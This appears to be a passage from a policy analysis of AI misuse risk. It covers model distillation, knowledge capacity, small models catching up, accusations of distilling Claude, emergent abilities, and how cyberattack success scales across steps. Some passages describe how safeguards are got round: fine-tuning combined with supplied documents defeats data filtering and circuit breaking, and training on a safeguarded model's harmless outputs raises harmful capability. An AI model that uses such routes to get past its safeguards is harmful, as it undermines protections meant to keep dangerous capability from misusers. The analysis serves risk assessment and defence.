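Only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked solutions were correct, so the model evidently did not need reliable answers to learn from them, and 1,000 examples could not have taught it much new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the model already had a latent ability to reason, learned from the enormous amount of text in its original training. If so, the examples mainly taught the model to use that ability.

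The team had to create the large pool first so that it could choose 1,000 good examples from it. Models trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, or by length or variety alone, scored around 30 points lower on average. The team's result also depends on a strong starting model, and it fell well short of the 72.6% that DeepSeek reached with 800 times as many examples. Still, an organization that can download a good open-weight model doesn't need a large budget for this kind of training.

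The new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME, 56.7% to 44.6%. On the science questions it lost, 59.6% to 73.3%.

### How many facts fit into a model

DeepSeek's smallest student model showed the same weakness. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics, but its 33.8% on the science questions is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Science questions require reasoning, but they also require facts that nobody can work out by thinking carefully, such as the properties of an obscure enzyme. A model can use the habit of checking a result on thousands of problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately.

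Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much models can store by training them on artificial collections of facts. They estimate in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that a model holds about two bits of knowledge per parameter. With eight bits to a byte, the capacity is

**gigabytes of knowledge = 2 × billions of parameters / 8**

At about two bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters, about the size of gpt-oss-20b, can hold roughly 5 gigabytes of facts, and a model with a trillion can hold about 250 gigabytes. These figures are for facts in their most compact form, which takes up far less space than text. For example, the founding year of a university is one of about 500 plausible years, so storing it takes about nine bits, or four to five parameters. Other estimates go up to almost four bits per parameter, but the larger model still has 50 times as much room.

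Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A small model can therefore store widely published hazardous facts if they appeared often enough in its training data. Limited capacity matters most for rare facts, such as a detail that appears in only one specialist paper.

A test of real models supports this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, closely enough to estimate a model's size from its answers, though the estimate may be off by a factor of three.

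The test also compared older and newer models of the same size. If facts had become as compressible as other abilities, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was 1.6 points a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li chose questions that can't be answered by reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about knowledge that a model can partly infer. For isolated facts, though, newer small models seem to have almost no advantage over older ones.

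Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. They need less computation than their size suggests, but their total parameter count predicted their knowledge better than their active parameter count did. This limits the savings for a home user, whose computer has to store the entire model even though it uses only a small part at a time.

Longer reasoning does not help much on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models, including some of DeepSeek's distilled ones, and reached this conclusion. Adding "Wait" to a model's reasoning can make it recheck a calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

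### Giving a small model the missing facts

A document can give a model knowledge it lacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed this with models that had learned almost nothing about hazardous biology. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training data.

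The filtered models kept their other abilities, and on one type of question about hazardous biology they did no better than chance. They also held up well against fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The researchers then had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered these well when they were given the relevant summary with each question.

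Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects. It stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial after reading the summary, so the test shows that a filtered model can look up an answer, which a person could also do. They acknowledge that a model probably offers limited uplift when its user could run the same search directly.

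That reassurance is weaker for a project that requires combining dozens of papers and noticing which of them conflict, because a model that reasons well could help a novice do that. The study can't show how much it would help, since its models were not trained to reason. Their developers stopped training once the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a public quiz about hazardous biology, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

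A small model's usefulness therefore depends on whether the facts a task requires are written down. In hacking they often are, because the attacker can give the model the program's source code. In biology, some of the necessary skill is tacit, and a search engine helps only if the user knows what to look for. This may be why closed models lead open-weight ones by more on rare expert knowledge than on general molecular biology. When the facts are written down, a private collection of papers can be as useful to a misuser as a larger model, and no company sees what the user reads in it.

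### How quickly small models catch up

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. That is faster than Toner's estimate of a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip, but Epoch AI compared models on general tests rather than on a single task. A particular misuse may take longer.

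The "densing law" expresses the same trend in terms of size. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, who proposed it in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), define a model's capability density as

**density = parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well / parameters the model has**

A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a reference model of 20 billion has a density of 2. According to Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, the highest density among 29 open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed level of performance falls from 70 billion to 7 billion in

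**3.3 × log₂(70 / 7) = 11 months**

This agrees well with Epoch AI's figure. But after three years, the same formula would shrink the 70 billion parameters to about 37 million, far fewer than the smallest model in Li's test has. In Li's own, more modest example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. The law is a reasonable summary of recent progress on common tests but a poor basis for predicting years ahead. *Densing Law of LLMs* cautions that nobody can yet measure a model's capability in absolute terms. Its estimates depend on widely used benchmarks, which developers may tune their models for.

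Distillation is only one cause of this progress. Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

Better methods help the largest developers too. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of greater efficiency: more people can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and those who already spend the most get better models for their money (the "performance effect"). If efficiency doubles, someone with $1,000 can train a model that used to cost $2,000, and a company with $100 million can train one that used to cost $200 million. Small models therefore keep catching up with last year's best models while the newest ones move ahead. Defenders may be able to use those newer models to prepare before small models catch up.

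Small models already do surprisingly well in security tests. Qwen 3.8 has only 27 billion parameters, but it outperformed GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in a web service. With the common compression to four bits per parameter, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

Tan and colleagues propose that medium-sized models may be best for security work, because a large model predicts text so well that it corrects for the oddity that reveals an attack. They found that larger models represented normal and malicious web inputs more similarly, and that scores on a security benchmark peaked at a medium size among 12 models. This evidence is weak because the 12 models differ in much more than size, and the researchers assumed the formula that produces the peak rather than deriving it. The benchmark also tests judging code, network traffic and system records, so it does not show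 that a medium-sized model would be better at writing exploits.

### Accusations of copying Claude

DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher. A company can also use a competitor's closed model, by sending it large numbers of requests and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

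In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Anthropic also says that seven Chinese developers have run distillation campaigns since the February announcement, and that Alibaba used written-out reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

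In a September 8 advisory, US agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had answered the allegations when it published its article. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not replied to a request from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* for comment on the accusations. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that distillation is common throughout the industry.

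Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees, but it objects to the fake accounts and to copying without permission. Fortune (2026) notes that it is hard to say where standard industry practice ends, and that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

### How much the copying explains

Anthropic said in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The company has a commercial interest in this claim and uses it to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The evidence of copying is detailed, but most of it comes from Anthropic's own records. As EconoTimes points out, neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

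The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped a company's models. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, but some may not have been used for training. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems. It says Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Small numbers can also matter, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped it a good deal or hardly at all.

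Other evidence suggests that these companies can make progress without distilling foreign models. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to imitate. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, although the public could not use Mythos Preview and Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill it. Copying Mythos Preview's answers therefore probably does not explain the result, though better general reasoning learned from other models might have contributed. To measure the effect of distillation properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the copied material and compare the two.

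A model trained on another model's reasoning could become more dangerous even if the answers it copies are harmless. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even though the training exchanges contained little about either. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, also found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers can increase the open-weight model's harmful capabilities.

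A student model can learn a large model's reasoning ability by imitating its answers, but it can't learn the filters that run outside the model. In DeepSeek's tests on HarmBench, which measures responses to harmful requests, R1 received a safety score of 89.3% with the company's external filter and 35.0% without it. Part of the difference came from requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which do not pose a catastrophic risk.

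The requests used for this kind of copying look like ordinary programming or data analysis, so a filter that blocks dangerous answers cannot prevent it. Anthropic has to recognize patterns across many accounts instead. Bans seem to delay the copying more than they stop it. When Anthropic shut down one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. MiniMax also adapted quickly, redirecting nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

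## Whether usefulness for harm rises smoothly or in steps

Small models keep improving, but steady improvement in a model does not always steadily increase what people can do with it. In the persuasion experiments, larger models were only slightly more persuasive. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely produced working Firefox exploits, while Claude Mythos Preview did so routinely. This difference matters because safeguards achieve much more on the first model that makes some harm practical than on one that is slightly better than the last.

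### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, are missing in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. They defined an ability as emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on smaller models give little warning of them.

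Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring creates much of the jump. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with nine of ten digits correct, so a model can improve a great deal before its score rises. When they used continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, most of the curves became smooth.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three measures began to improve only after the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level, so changing the measure did not remove the tipping point. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues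 had allowed that some jumps could be genuine. The paper reports one in which several continuous measures change abruptly together.

Chance can also affect how a skill appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. With some random numbers, performance jumps as models grow, and with others it rises smoothly. The probability that a model learns a skill can therefore increase gradually even if each model either has the skill or lacks it. The evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained language models, because repeating a large training run many times would cost too much. If the finding holds for large models, two developers with the same budget could train similar models and only one of the models might have the skill.

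*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) is more directly relevant to misuse because it separates the steps of a task from the final result. It tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose sharply. The model just above the jump had less than half the parameters of the one just below it, but its developer had trained it on three times as much text.

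The researchers then tried to predict the five best models' results from the weaker models' results. The predictions worked for every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The paper suggests that small errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows it rising smoothly. For misuse, the right measure depends on what the attacker needs. An exploit that almost works does not give the attacker control of a computer, so all-or-nothing scoring suits it. A phishing email with two clumsy sentences may still get clicks, so a graded score describes its usefulness better.

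### Thirty-two steps in a row

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

**chance of completing the task = pⁿ**

For a task of 32 steps, the length of one of AISI's simulated network attacks, this gives:

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Steps with a 50% chance of completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 13.5 |
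| 0.99 | 72.5% | 69 |

Someone who uses the model for one step at a time would see its success rate rise from 90% to 99%, while someone who needs it to complete the whole attack would see its success rate rise from one in 29 attempts to almost three in four.

AISI's own results show a similar contrast. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. The average rose by just over a third, while complete attacks rose from zero to three in ten attempts.

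The formula does not fit these results perfectly. If all steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would correspond to 95.3% success per step. Opus 4.6 should then have completed about 22% of its runs, with only a 9% chance of no success in ten. Some steps are probably much harder than others, so models tend to get stuck at the same places, though ten runs are too few to establish this.

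Irregular, the security company that tested GLM-5.3, has found a similar difference between single skills and whole operations. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports steady improvement over 18 months on easy and medium tasks that each test one skill. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex could find a flaw in an unfamiliar encryption protocol and recover the protected text, but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which require a long chain of actions. In figures that Epoch AI collected in June 2026, Opus 4.8 completed 17% of its runs on that benchmark, Mythos Preview 29% and Mythos 5 37%. These scores look more like a steep rise than a single jump.

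The biology laboratory trial showed a similar pattern. More people reached most of the intermediate steps with models than without them, but no more finished the core tasks.

### Retries, human help and shared failures

Retries can remove much of the step. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can repeat a failed step once. If the attempts are independent, its success per step is

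**1 − (1 − 0.90)² = 0.99**

Allowing one retry per step therefore raises the chance of completing the task from 3.4% to 72.5%, the same chance the better model has. Restarting the whole task helps less, since ten full attempts give a 29% chance of at least one success. Retrying a step works only if the model notices that the step failed and the failure doesn't ruin the rest of the attack.

AISI's simulated networks make retrying easier because nobody is defending them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. With such defenders, a failed step may end the operation, so the formula without retries becomes more realistic.

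A person can also take over where the model is weak. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 30 steps but only 30% of the time at each of the other two. It completes the whole task 6.7% of the time, but if a skilled user completes the two hard steps, the chance rises to 74%. Uren describes a real division of this kind in June 2026, when open-weight models could not run automated campaigns by themselves but were already speeding up the work of expert hackers.

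The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently, which is often wrong. If a model understands the target in 90% of its runs and then does everything right, but misunderstands it in the other 10% and does everything wrong, each step succeeds 90% of the time and so does the whole attack. In this extreme case, overall success rises exactly as fast as success per step, with no sudden jump in usefulness.

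Retries also help less when attempts fail for the same reason. If a model fails 10% of the time at each step and retrying can't fix half of those failures, unlimited retries raise its success rate per step only to 95%. It would then complete all the 32 steps 19% of the time, whereas it would nearly always complete them if every failure were random.

### Evidence from ordinary work

The question of whether long tasks behave like chains applies to ordinary work as well as misuse. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate 41 models' answers to about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from the workers' own fields. The workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits.

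When tasks were ten times as long, success fell by about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to roughly 53%. If the longer task were equivalent to ten of the shorter ones in a row, success would have fallen to 0.60¹⁰, or 0.6%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually on short and long tasks of this kind at once, rather than suddenly becoming able to do one group of them.

A likely reason is that a long report can contain a weak paragraph and still be acceptable. Software often has to work as a whole, and the study cites earlier research in which success fell steeply as coding tasks got longer. The slope also varied between occupations, and in about half of them it was indistinguishable from zero.

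None of the tasks involved crime, but phishing emails and propaganda articles are also short texts that can be useful without being perfect. Their usefulness probably rises gradually too, until better writing stops making much difference. Abusive images seem similar, since people who already had a usable generator still moved to better ones. The chain calculation applies better to exploits and network attacks, and to laboratory work in which one spoiled sample can waste all the earlier steps.

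The study also found that models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones most on short tasks and less on long ones. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Choosing a small model does not seem to rule out long tasks, at least for text-based work.

### Attackers with different skills

Even if a task has a sharp threshold for each user, the threshold will be lower for some users than for others. Suppose a task has 32 steps. Specialists can do 24 themselves and leave eight to the model, hobbyists leave 16, and novices leave all 32. Each group contains 100 people, who never fail at their own steps and who attempt the task only if the chance of success is at least 40%.

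| Group | Steps left to the model | Success per step 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| Hobbyists | 16 | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| Novices | 32 | 3% | 19% | 72% |
| **People who go ahead** | | **100** | **200** | **300** |

The weakest model is good enough for the specialists, the next one for the hobbyists too, and the best one for everybody. With dozens of groups instead of three, each small gain in ability would make the model good enough for a few more people, and the number of people it could help would rise almost smoothly.

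The result depends on the size of the groups. With ten specialists, 100 hobbyists and 1,000 novices, the three models would enable 10, 110 and 1,110 people, so most of the increase would come with the third model. The specialists may also have been able to do the whole job without a model, in which case not all of their 43% is uplift.

Attackers differ in patience as well as skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) classifies them partly by how long they can pursue a goal, because a patient attacker can wait for a good moment and learn from failed attempts. In the 32-step example, a more patient attacker can retry more times, so one person may succeed where another with the same skills and the same model fails. The paper uses proxies, such as how long intruders stay in a network before someone notices them, to estimate how patience varies. It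 acknowledges that nobody collected these data to study misuse of AI.

### Doubling times in hacking

According to Clark's *Import AI 452* (2026), Lyptus Research based its estimates of hacking ability on seven existing benchmarks and a new dataset of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate.

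According to The Decoder, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds, while GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

The horizons depend heavily on the method. In a forerunner of the study, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Going from six minutes to 3.1 hours takes about five doublings, or more than two years at either study's recent rate, but the studies were only about eight months apart. Most of the difference therefore presumably comes from the method. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, lists the use of single-shot tests as one of the forerunner's limitations. The two studies still agree fairly well on the pace, as the forerunner found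 a doubling time of about five months.

The longest tasks in the newer study take a human about 6.8 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the research. The 10.5-hour horizon that GPT-5.3 Codex reached with more tokens is therefore an extrapolation.

A steady exponential in horizons does not mean that tasks become possible overnight. In the 32-step example, the number of steps a model can complete half the time rises from 6.6 to 69 as success per step goes from 0.90 to 0.99. At the recent rate, this takes

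**5.7 × log₂(69 / 6.6) = 19 months**

The chance of completing the attack would rise from 3% at the start to 19% after about six months and 72% after 19 months. That rise is steep, but a defender who followed the trend would have more than a year's warning.

### The jump in exploit writing

The trend has not stayed steady. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in every attempt, so the test could not measure the limit of its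 abilities.

Epoch AI found a big jump in exploit writing on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each of 16 capabilities that an exploit achieves, so the jump is not just a result of all-or-nothing scoring. ExploitGym, an all-or-nothing benchmark, also showed a jump. But the much larger contrast in Anthropic's Firefox test comes partly from the scoring, since a few especially useful flaws accounted for most of the complete successes.

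Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend helps to show how large the jump was. As a rough illustration, suppose that seven months on its index correspond to seven months of growth in Lyptus Research's time horizons. The horizon would then be higher than expected by a factor of

**2^(7 / 5.7) = 2.3**

In the 32-step example, a model expected to complete the attack 19% of the time would instead complete it 50% of the time. Someone who needed the whole attack to work would notice a large improvement from a single release, when it would normally have come gradually.

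Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 only about three months ahead of trend. It also notes that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Further training can therefore take a model over a threshold, which an evaluation of an early version may miss.

### What each shape means for safeguards

For a chain of independent steps, there is a simple way to calculate how much closed models' safeguards withhold. Lyptus Research's estimate of the open-weight lag, 5.7 months, equals its recent doubling time, so an open-weight model trails by one doubling. It can complete half as many steps at the same level of reliability, which means that

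**open-weight model's chance of success = (closed model's chance of success)²**

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 19% | 4% | 16 |
| 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 72% | 53% | 20 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 |

Under these assumptions, closed models' safeguards never reduce the available success rate by more than 25 percentage points. This reduction is largest while the task is going from difficult to feasible and then shrinks, even though the open-weight model stays the same number of months behind. In relative terms, the protection is greatest at the beginning, when the closed model succeeds about 30 times as often as the open-weight one.

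If usefulness rises in a step, the difference between closed and open-weight models can be much larger. When an attack requires a skill that open-weight models lack, they have no chance of success, and safeguards withhold all the help the closed model could give. Protecting the first model with that skill gives defenders a clear period to prepare before open-weight models gain it. Exploit writing in the spring and summer of 2026 was close to this case, at least for people who could not write exploits themselves. The period was short, but developers knew which model to protect and which software to repair first.

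If usefulness for harm rises smoothly, protecting each new release withholds only a small increase. A propagandist has little reason to break into a model that writes slightly more persuasive messages than last year's, and keeping that model from the public would prevent little harm. These increases can still add up over several years if developers compare each release only with the last. Protecting a release also withholds less when a mixed population of attackers turns a step into a gradual rise. In the example with three groups of 100, withholding the middle model delays only the hobbyists, because the specialists can already use the weaker one.

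Developers also have to know where the step is before their models reach it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that clear thresholds for extreme hacking risks are inherently hard to set, because new flaws appear, old ones disappear, and techniques that are advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. A threshold can therefore move in either direction even if the models don't change.

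Measuring intermediate steps can give some warning. In the Korean study, results on these steps were predictable from weaker models even though the final scores were not. Similarly, in AISI's network test, Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average, two months before Mythos Preview completed it. If only complete attacks had been counted, Opus 4.6 would have looked no more dangerous than a model that failed at the first step.
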